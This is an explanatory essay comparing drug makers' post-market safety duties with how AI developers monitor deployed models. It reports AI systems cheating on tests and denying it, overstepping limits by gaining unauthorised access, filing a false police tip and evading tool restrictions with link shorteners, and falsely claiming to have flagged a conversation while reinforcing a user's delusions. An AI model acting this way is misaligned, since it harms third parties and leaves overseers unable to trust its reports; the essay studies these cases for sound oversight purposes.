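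Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five of the leading models it examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Asking a model whether it has misbehaved is therefore a poor substitute for reading the record of what it did. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes another British evaluation, in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

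Some outside testers now work inside AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. This gives them access that running a public benchmark does not. Such arrangements still raise questions about the testers' independence and the state of the science, which Huo (2026) discusses in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

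### What system cards disclose

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. OpenAI's cards report on disallowed content, such as harassment and advice on wrongdoing, and on misaligned actions, such as lying to the user about tools. The scores for disallowed content come partly from difficult prompts that had already caused trouble for earlier models. Williams and colleagues set those scores for GPT-5.4 beside the rates they measured once the model was in use:

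| Category | Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

A reader who took the scores as frequencies would think that the model harassed people in a fifth of its replies, when the real figure was about one in 1,600. The scores also don't rank the categories correctly. Violence scored three times as high as hate on the difficult prompts but was about a third as common as hate in real use. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but about one in 8,800 of its replies to real users was unsafe in this way.

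System cards are still useful evidence of what a company was looking for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) explains that the company also monitors models during training and internal use, replays conversations, and has auditors try to make its models misbehave. A court could compare these practices with another developer's.

Among the categories that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4, emotional reliance and mental health are the closest to the long-conversation example. From the replays, the team predicted 10.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies and later measured 32.1. For mental health, it predicted 3.1 and measured 5.2. A developer that tracks these categories can hardly say that nobody had thought of the danger, but it may still underestimate how many users are affected.

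## What must a drug maker learn after its product is on sale?

OpenAI's replayed conversations understated how often GPT-5.4 would foster emotional reliance in real use. Drug regulators assume that the trials a company runs before selling a medicine will also miss some of its harms, so they require the company to keep looking for as long as people take it. This work of detecting, assessing and preventing the harmful effects of medicines is called pharmacovigilance. Few industries have such detailed duties to learn from a product's use, so drug makers are an obvious model for anyone writing similar duties for AI developers.

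### Why trials miss harms

A drug for a long-term illness can reach the market after only about 1,500 people have taken it. ICH E1, a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators agreed in 1994, suggests that total, with 300 to 600 of them taking the drug for six months and 100 for a year. If none of the 1,500 suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500, by the rule of three. By the same rule, a harm that takes a year to develop could affect 3% of patients without appearing in any of the 100 who took the drug for that long.

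Trials also tend to leave out the people a drug is most likely to hurt. Researchers usually exclude pregnant women, people with other serious illnesses and people who take certain other medicines. Excluding them makes the results easier to interpret, but doctors later prescribe the drug to many people in these groups.

Modern drug safety surveillance grew out of the thalidomide disaster. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects, especially of the limbs, in more than 10,000 children. Individual doctors saw one or two babies with a very rare deformity, but nobody was collecting their observations. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the cases to thalidomide, and the company withdrew it in West Germany within days.

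In December 1960 a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, had already written to the *British Medical Journal* about a different danger, nerve damage in patients who took thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), saw the letter and pressed the applicant for more evidence. The FDA never approved the drug for sale as a sedative. In 1962 Congress required makers to prove that a new drug was safe and effective before selling it. Britain began collecting doctors' reports on yellow cards in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling national reports in 1968.

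### From a report to a new label

The main US rule is 21 CFR 314.80, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR). A maker must promptly review information about adverse events from any source, foreign or domestic, including its own studies, medical journals and unpublished papers, and must have written procedures for doing so. An adverse event is a harm that follows use of the drug, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. The definition includes harm from overdose, abuse and withdrawal, so a company can't ignore a report because the patient misused the product.

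The company then assesses whether the event was serious and whether it was unexpected. Serious events include death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis.

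This meaning of "unexpected" differs from "unforeseeable" in a negligence case. Under the rule, an event can be unexpected even if any pharmacologist could have predicted it from the way the drug works. The company therefore can't avoid reporting an event by arguing that experts anticipated it. Its staff can usually tell whether an event is unexpected by reading the label.

The company must report any serious and unexpected event to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It doesn't have to decide first whether the drug was responsible, unless the case comes from a study conducted after the drug went on sale. It reports those cases only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. This exception makes sense because a study records whatever happens to its participants, including many coincidences, whereas a doctor who reports a case voluntarily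 usually suspects the drug.

The company must also investigate each of these cases, and send any new information within another 15 days. If it can't learn more, it should keep a record of how it tried. A distributor named on the label has the same duty to report, but may instead pass serious cases to the maker within five days. This keeps the maker from missing complaints that customers sent to another company.

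Other cases go into periodic reports, which are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and then every year. Each report must analyse the period's cases, including the urgent ones, and list what the company has done in response, such as starting a study or changing the label. The company must keep its records for ten years, and the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval if the company fails to keep them or to report. A report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may still deny that it did.

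Since 2007 the FDA has had the power to order a drug maker to run a study or clinical trial of a serious risk after approval. The agency must first find that ordinary reports and its own monitoring of health records would not be enough to assess the risk. If the evidence supports a warning, the company must change the label, and most of the litigation is about when the company should have changed it.

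### The European system

The European Union has similar duties, which the European Medicines Agency explains in a set of guidelines called good pharmacovigilance practice. The main differences are in what companies must report quickly and how they must organise the work:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Cases due within 15 days | Serious and unexpected events | All serious suspected reactions |
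| Less urgent cases | In the next periodic report | Non-serious reactions in the EU within 90 days |
| Periodic reviews | Every quarter for three years, then every year | Normally every six months for two years after launch, every year for the next two, then every three years |
| Named person in charge | Not required by 21 CFR 314.80 | A qualified person who lives and works in the EU |
| Risk management plan | Only if the FDA requires one | Required with a new application |

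The qualified person must be permanently available to the company and is responsible for its whole safety system. If regulators ask why nobody acted on a series of complaints, the company can't easily answer that each department thought another was handling them.

In Europe, a drug maker must write a risk management plan before it may sell a drug. The plan lists the drug's important known risks, potential risks and missing information, and sets out how the company will reduce the risks it knows about. If the trials included hardly anyone over 75, the plan might list older patients as missing information and describe a study to fill the gap. The company must write down what it hasn't studied, even though it may benefit in a lawsuit from saying little about it. Anyone can later check whether the company did the studies it promised.

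### How a signal emerges from reports

A signal is evidence that suggests a new causal link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to call for investigation. A single well-documented case can be enough, particularly if the patient recovers after stopping the drug and falls ill again after restarting it. The American report form includes questions about both. But regulators' databases hold millions of reports, so analysts also use statistics to decide which to read first.

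One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug with the event, and b is the number that link the drug with any other event. c and d are the same counts for all other drugs.

Suppose a database holds 400 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them (5%) mention liver failure. It also holds 20,000 reports about all other drugs, and 200 of those (1%) mention liver failure. The ratio of the two percentages is 5. If the new drug's percentage were also 1%, analysts would expect four reports of liver failure instead of 20.

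Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed the thresholds that many analysts still use. The ratio should be at least 2, there should be at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, should be at least 4. In this example chi-squared is about 55, and the drug easily meets all three thresholds. Evans and colleagues applied the thresholds to 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain and found 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that doctors already recognised, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illnesses, and 17% needed further evaluation.

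A high ratio does not prove that the drug caused the harm. The formula uses the number of reports, not the number of people who took the drug, which could be 10,000 or ten million. The illness being treated may have caused the harm, as when people who take an antidepressant attempt suicide because they are depressed. Publicity can also inflate the ratio. If a newspaper story prompted doctors to send in 20 more reports of liver failure, the ratio would rise from 5 to 9.5 even though the drug was no more dangerous.

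A low ratio doesn't prove safety either. Suppose an older drug well known to damage the liver adds another 800 reports of liver failure to the comparison group. Liver failure would then make up almost 5% of the reports about other drugs, and the new drug's ratio would fall to about 1. Analysts can find such hidden signals by removing the older drug's reports and recalculating, but only if they think to do so.

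### How many cases go unreported

Someone has to notice a harm, suspect the drug and take the trouble to report it, and usually this doesn't happen. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with the number of reactions found by more thorough methods. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

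At the first of these rates, the 20 reports of liver failure would represent about 330 cases. A company shouldn't simply multiply its reports this way, because the rate varies widely between drugs and some reported events are coincidences. But a company that treats 20 reports as 20 cases will almost certainly underestimate the danger.

Under-reporting also makes some harms much harder to find than others. A doctor who delivers a baby with missing limbs will look for an explanation, but a doctor whose 68-year-old arthritis patient has a heart attack already has several and may never think of the painkiller. A drug that makes a common illness more common can injure many people without producing an obvious signal, and finding the harm usually takes a controlled study.

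### When the evidence requires a warning

A US drug maker must revise the warnings section of its label as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between the drug and a clinically significant hazard. The company can't wait until causation is definitely established, as the Third Circuit explained in *In re Fosamax* (2024). The threshold is lower for the label's adverse reactions section, where there need only be some basis to believe that the drug causes the event.

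The FDA does not want companies to warn of every possible risk, because doctors may overlook an important warning among many trivial ones, and patients may refuse a useful drug for fear of a speculative risk. Companies can add or strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA's approval, but only if new information meets the same causal standard as for a required warning. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected when the FDA proposed this rule. It saw no reason to require equally strong evidence for a voluntary early warning, and feared that needed changes would come late.

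The leading case on who is responsible for the label is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein. The drug entered an artery, where it causes gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned of gangrene from accidental injection into an artery, but did not specifically warn that direct injection was much riskier than a drip, which would have almost eliminated the danger.

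A Vermont jury found Wyeth negligent and its warnings inadequate. Wyeth argued that federal law overrode the claim, because the FDA had approved the label and the company had no new information that would have let it change the wording on its own. The Court disagreed and held that the maker is responsible for its label at all times. It added that new information includes new analyses of old data. Levine had shown that in at least 20 earlier cases, an injection had led to gangrene and an amputation. Wyeth had told the FDA about the first, in 1967, and had worked with the agency to change the label. As more cases followed, it could have analysed them together and strengthened the warning.

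The twenty cases averaged fewer than one a year over more than three decades, and each might have looked like a clinician's mistake. The trial judge found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given more than passing attention to the choice between injection and drip. A company can therefore file every report on time and still fail in its duty if nobody looks for a pattern in the reports. The Court also thought it reasonable to expect more of the maker than of the FDA, because the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and makers had better access to information about their own drugs.

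A drug maker can blame the FDA for a missing warning only in narrow circumstances. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), reprinted by FindLaw, the Supreme Court held that a company in Wyeth's position must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA said it would not approve one. A judge decides whether this happened. A company that withheld an unfavourable analysis from the FDA could not use this defence.

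That case concerned Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax, which slows the breakdown of old bone. More than 500 patients blamed it for unusual thigh bone fractures they suffered between 1999 and 2010. Merck's scientists had worried as early as 1990 that the drug might prevent tiny cracks from healing, and the company mentioned this theoretical risk to the FDA before the agency approved the drug in 1995. Doctors then reported fractures, and one wrote that hospital staff had begun to call the injury the "Fosamax fracture". Merck's statistical analysis of the reports found a significant incidence of thigh fractures.

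In 2008 Merck asked to add a warning about "stress fractures". The FDA refused, partly because it was not clear that stress fractures were related to the more serious breaks that doctors had described. It let Merck list the thigh fractures as an adverse reaction, but a full warning appeared only in 2011, on the FDA's order. Justice Alito agreed with the result but thought the majority had given a one-sided account. He noted that the FDA had been studying the problem for years, and had announced after the refusal that its data did not show "a clear connection" between this class of drugs and the fractures.

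The FDA's uncertainty is good but not conclusive evidence for Merck, because there can be reasonable evidence of a link before the link is clear. A task force reported in September 2010 that causation was still not established, but that the risk seemed to rise with longer use and that fractures might be under-reported. The Third Circuit eventually ruled that the FDA's refusal of Merck's wording did not block the patients' claims, but it did not decide whether Merck should have warned them sooner. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corporation v. Albrecht*, 2025).

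### Vioxx

The best-known dispute about what a drug maker should have concluded from its own data is over Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib). Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach and helps blood clot. Merck designed Vioxx to block only the other enzyme, so that it would relieve pain with fewer ulcers. The drug went on sale in 1999.

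*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) tested this advantage in a trial called VIGOR, which randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen for a median of nine months. Serious stomach problems were about half as common with Vioxx. But 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients. The article described this as a lower rate with naproxen rather than a higher rate with Vioxx, and gave percentages without the number of heart attacks.

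Five years later, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by the editors of the journal that had published the trial, reported that the article's figures reflected 17 heart attacks with Vioxx and four with naproxen, but left out three more in the Vioxx group. The full count was 20 to four, a fivefold difference, or about one extra heart attack a year for every 170 patients who took Vioxx instead of naproxen. An internal memorandum showed that at least two of the article's authors knew of the three cases in July 2000, more than four months before publication. The article's authors replied in 2006 that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date, set in advance, for counting heart problems. The editors were not satisfied, because the trial had counted stomach problems for a month longer.

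Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does, by making blood less likely to clot. The trial's designers had recognised before the results were known that patients on naproxen might have fewer clots, and had arranged for independent committees to review heart problems for a later pooled analysis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* notes that the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

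The size of the difference was evidence against Merck's explanation. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents perhaps a third. But the estimate was imprecise because there were so few cases. On the published count, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of heart attack rates on Vioxx to those on naproxen began at 1.39, which would require naproxen to prevent only 28%. With the three missing cases, it began at 1.68, which would require 40%. Omitting those cases therefore made Merck's explanation look more plausible.

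Merck's defenders could also cite other trials. Konstam and colleagues (2001), some of whom worked for Merck, pooled trials with more than 28,000 patients. They found more heart attacks, strokes and similar events with Vioxx than with naproxen, but not more than with a placebo or other painkillers. This supported the naproxen explanation, but only weakly, because the comparison with placebo was compatible with anything from Vioxx halving the risk to raising it by 38%.

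Critics thought Merck should have reached a different conclusion years earlier. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that researchers raised concerns in 2001, and that a 2002 analysis using unpublished FDA data found a significant increase in serious clotting events. Jüni and colleagues (2004) combined the randomised trials in the order their results became available. In the trials available by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those in the comparison groups, and the result hardly depended on whether the comparison was with naproxen. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. Their study appeared after the withdrawal and had the benefit of hindsight, but it used results that Merck or the FDA could have combined at the time.

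The answer came from a trial, this time with a placebo group, that Merck was running on about 2,600 people to see whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that 3.5% of the patients on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of those on placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). Topol, a cardiologist and one of Merck's main critics, objected that the danger had come to light "only by happenstance", in a trial that excluded people with heart disease.

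In 2006 the journal corrected the trial's article to remove its claims that the difference became significant only after 18 months, because Merck had described the statistical test wrongly. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* repeats the original finding, which would help explain why shorter trials had missed the difference.

It is debatable whether Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx in 2000, since the drug spared some patients dangerous stomach bleeding and the placebo comparisons were not alarming. The case for an early warning is much stronger. Whichever explanation was right, patients in VIGOR had more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen, and a doctor choosing between the two drugs needed to know that. Merck had the full count by July 2000, but the label did not include VIGOR's heart results until April 2002, and even then it presented them as a precaution.

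The case for a proper trial of heart risk is also strong. A company that explains away a fivefold difference should test its explanation, particularly when millions of people are taking the drug. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) called for formal processes to follow up suspicions of serious harm. In 2000 the FDA could ask Merck for a heart-risk trial but had little power to compel one once the drug was on sale. A 2007 law, passed partly in response to Vioxx, let the FDA order studies and label changes.

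## How much can a developer learn from a model in use?

A developer that runs an assistant on its own servers can usually keep a copy of every conversation, whereas a drug maker depends on doctors and patients to report what went wrong. In the long-conversation example, the developer may therefore already have records of all 250 daily failures. Whether it should have known about them depends on how hard they are to find among 50 million conversations and on what the records leave out.

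### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

The usual tool is a classifier, a program that reads a conversation and flags it if it seems to contain a particular problem. Suppose the developer has one that catches 90% of confirmed delusions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other conversations. It flags 225 of the day's 250 failures. But it also flags 0.1% of nearly 50 million innocent conversations, which is about 50,000. The chance that a flagged conversation is a real failure is therefore

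225 / (225 + 50,000) ≈ 0.45%

or about one in 220. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Confirmed delusions in the example are 20 times rarer than that disease.

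If the family argues that the developer should have known this man was in danger, this arithmetic helps the developer, because reading each day's flags at ten minutes per conversation would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. The arithmetic is a much weaker defense against the claim that the developer should have known its assistant confirms delusions. One reviewer could read 670 flagged conversations in about three weeks and would have a 95% chance of finding at least one real case. Without the classifier, the developer would have to review about 600,000 randomly chosen conversations for the same chance.

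A classifier is a poor way to measure how common such a rare failure is. If its false alarm rate were 0.11% instead of 0.1%, it would produce 5,000 more flags a day, about 20 times the number of failures. The developer also can't easily learn what the classifier misses, because only one in two million unflagged conversations contains one of the 25 missed failures. Engineers have to test the classifier on cases they already know about, which may be easier to recognise than the rest.

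### What a second review changes

Developers can pass flagged conversations to a slower and more careful model, and then to people. Suppose the second model keeps 90% of the real failures and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. About 200 real failures and 500 false alarms remain, and 15 people could read them all. The developer catches 81% of failures instead of 90%, but almost 30% of the conversations its staff read are real failures.

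This works only if the two models make different mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a novelist's chat about a paranoid character, for example. If the second model dismissed only 90% of the false alarms, 5,000 innocent conversations would remain, and the developer would need more than 100 reviewers.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. A court might hesitate to say that a company knows what is in a conversation nobody there has read, but under the rule in *Zdunek*, a growing backlog of unread flags could be a reason to inquire.

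Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August, staff preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January.

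The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a method that catches only 47% of incidents would find four out of four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew in advance what these four looked like. A court can learn more from Anthropic's first search, which missed the fourth incident because it never covered the transcripts containing it. A developer that reports a clean search should be able to say which records the search left out.

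### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress:

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The first row represents 70,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. OpenAI called these figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

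The table counts people in difficulty, many of whom may have received careful replies. OpenAI also estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% across these areas, but it didn't give the rates before or after the update. Williams and colleagues later reported such rates for GPT-5.4 in their replay study.

Even experts do not always agree on what counts as a failure. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations, and the reviewers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The 0.1% false alarm rate in the long-conversation example is plausible only because most conversations are obviously harmless. It would probably be much higher among conversations with distressed users.

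After publishing these estimates, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that people with signs of psychosis used its product, and developers of similar assistants could read the same estimates. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. For self-harm and suicide, it built a set of difficult long conversations based on real situations, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

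On a new test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built its new mental health tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the older version's low score is partly a result of how the company chose the cases. That weakens the argument a plaintiff might make that the 27% proves the older version was dangerous and that a simple test would have revealed it.

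### Summaries and replays

A developer can also study conversations without having staff read them. In one approach, a model writes a short summary of each conversation without names or identifying details, and a program groups similar summaries. Analysts see only a description of each group and its size. Unlike a classifier, which finds only what its designers chose to look for, this method can reveal a problem nobody had thought of. For example, analysts might see a group labelled "users who believe they are being poisoned".

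To protect privacy, the program drops groups so small that analysts might identify someone. A sample of a million conversations would be expected to include five in which the assistant confirmed a user's delusion, and a rule that dropped groups smaller than 50 would hide them. The summaries may also omit the important fact. One might read "The user discussed his medication" when the assistant had agreed with him that his doctors were poisoning him.

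Some analyses measure how much a model is used rather than the harm it causes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to track how people use ChatGPT's individual plans over time. Such data can give a developer the number of uses it needs to calculate a failure rate, but not the number of failures.

OpenAI replays old conversations on a new version before releasing it, and replaying them is also useful after someone reports a failure. The developer can give the new version the man's conversation up to the harmful reply and generate the next reply 1,000 times. If the old version agreed with the delusion in 300 runs and the new one does in two, the fix has probably worked for that conversation. Like a replay before release, this tests only one reply, not the hours of talk that led to it.

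### Complaints and outside researchers

If an assistant confirms a user's delusion, the user is unlikely to complain at the time, because he thinks the answer is right. Complaints are more likely to come from relatives, or from the user after he recovers.

For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, a user who later recovered, to believe that he had found critical flaws in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler (2025) analysed his transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. When Brooks told ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. A user who believed ChatGPT's reply would have had no reason to complain anywhere else.

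Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing a severe psychological impact and offering his transcripts. They replied with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. When he asked them to send his report to the safety or legal team, he got a general message about the model's errors. A third attempt was no more successful. Adler sympathises with the support team, which gets an enormous number of questions. But a drug maker that received a comparable letter would have to review it promptly and follow it up if the event was serious and unexpected. Under *Feldman*, information in a complaint is clearly available to the company, even if its support staff don't understand it.

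Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that the company had a way to detect the problem, but not necessarily that anyone there saw a flag during the conversation. A single transcript, even a long one, is also no evidence of how often such episodes happen.

Other outsiders test the live product. Common Sense Media, which advises families about technology, found that guardrails OpenAI had promised for teenagers were not working as described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Another report described a failure of one particular protection (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Tests like these can show a developer that a safeguard it relies on is broken. The developer's own monitoring may miss the problem if the same faulty software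 supplies the data.

Doctors see what happens to some users after they talk to a model. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Judging whether such people are especially vulnerable would require comparing that figure with the share of first episodes among the centre's other psychosis patients. But a developer could act on the possibility before the question is settled, for instance by testing its assistant with simulated users whose delusions are new and not yet firmly held.

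### Incident databases

Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, including the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 10,196 AI-related incidents and hazards since 2014. No one can turn this count into a failure rate, because the count depends on what people notice and report, and the databases don't record how often people used each system.

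The databases are better evidence of what developers could have known. Once a public entry describes an assistant that reinforced a user's delusion, any developer can find it with a search, so it would probably count as accessible knowledge under the European rules. A developer might still argue that its model was different, but it would need tests to support that.

### A false tip to the police

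Sometimes nobody complains because nobody recognises what has happened. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. As the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

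Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip was sent. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that the company took more than two months to discover the tip.

Two days after telling the police, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups such behaviour into four categories: Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It described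 most of them as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training.

The false tip did little harm, but the delay matters when judging what a developer could have known. The evidence came from Anthropic's own work, and the recipient had no way to know an AI had written the message. An agent's actions are in some ways easier to monitor than an assistant's conversation. Submitting a form is a distinct event that software can log. A program could have listed every form Claude sent to an outside website, but someone would have had to think of making that list and then read it.

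### Proposals for adverse event reporting

Anthropic chose to publish these incidents, and another company might not have. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) observes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave after release. It compares this to social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically and policymakers learned of them late.

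In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a government-backed reporting system for the United States. Its designers would have to decide which events people must report, what each report should contain, who must send it and by when, who may read it, and what penalties and protections apply. The researchers compared 11 existing systems for drugs, transport and digital security, and reviewed 21 studies of how well such systems work.

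They recommend starting with a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches. The main developers would have to report these, and deployers and users could report other problems voluntarily. A broader duty might bring in so many trivial reports that the agency would struggle to find the serious ones, just as it is hard to find the classifier's 225 real failures among 50,000 false alarms. The list could grow as the agency gained experience.

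Legal protection would encourage people to report. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the US aviation regulator, protects people who report problems against civil liability and penalties such as losing a flying certificate. The AI Incident Database offers no formal protection. Gailmard and colleagues also want existing agencies to handle reports where possible, so reports of medical AI failures would go to the FDA. One reason is limited funding, since the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024.

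The researchers argue that a report triggered by an actual event leaves a company less discretion than a periodic assessment of its own risks. That is true only if the company learns of the event. In the long-conversation example, the developer has the transcript but doesn't know that the man stopped taking his medicine. His family and doctors know, but their reports would be voluntary. If people reported only 6% of the 91 injuries a year, the median rate for drug reactions, the agency would receive about five reports. Five might still be enough if the families attached the transcripts, because a single well-documented case can be a signal.

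### Algorithmovigilance

Balendran and colleagues write mainly about AI in healthcare. They use Embi's 2021 term "algorithmovigilance" and adapt five practices from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reports, a shared vocabulary, investigation of causes, and informing users about known harms.

A case report would contain much more than a computer log. Besides the system's version and the sequence of events, it would describe other equipment that affected the result and the conditions in which people were working. For example, a study of software for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics examined how it affected patients and nurses' decisions, which a log of the software's error rates would have left out.

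Balendran and colleagues suggest informing users through documents like those that accompany medicines, which rank side effects from very common (at least one patient in ten) to very rare (fewer than one in 10,000). On that scale, cases where the model confirmed a user's delusion would be very rare if the developer counted them across all conversations, but uncommon among long conversations with deluded users, where the rate was one in 200. Balendran and colleagues want the documents to give risks for particular groups of patients, and a psychiatrist would need the figure for deluded users here.

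Nobody fully understands how some widely prescribed drugs work, but regulators monitor their effects anyway. This answers a common objection to comparing AI with drugs, that nobody fully understands how AI models work.

### Where the comparison with drugs holds

| | Medicine | Assistant on the developer's servers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | Estimated from sales or prescriptions | Known | Mostly unknown |
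| Repeating a case | May injure the patient | Cheap, if the version and conversation still exist | Possible for anyone who has both |
| Where harm appears | Often in a clinic | Mostly away from the platform | Away from the developer's view |
| Life of the evidence | Often decades | Perhaps until the next update | As long as people use that version |
| Correcting a fault | A new label or a recall | An update, sometimes within days | A new version that users may ignore |

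An assistant's developer has an advantage over a drug maker because it knows how many conversations took place and can therefore calculate a rate for any failure it can recognise.

A developer can also rerun a conversation as often as it likes without endangering anyone, whereas a doctor can't ethically restart a suspected drug if the reaction might kill the patient. Balendran and colleagues recommend such tests, along with changing one part of the system at a time to find which part is responsible. These methods establish why the assistant agreed with the man, but not that its agreement made him stop his medicine.

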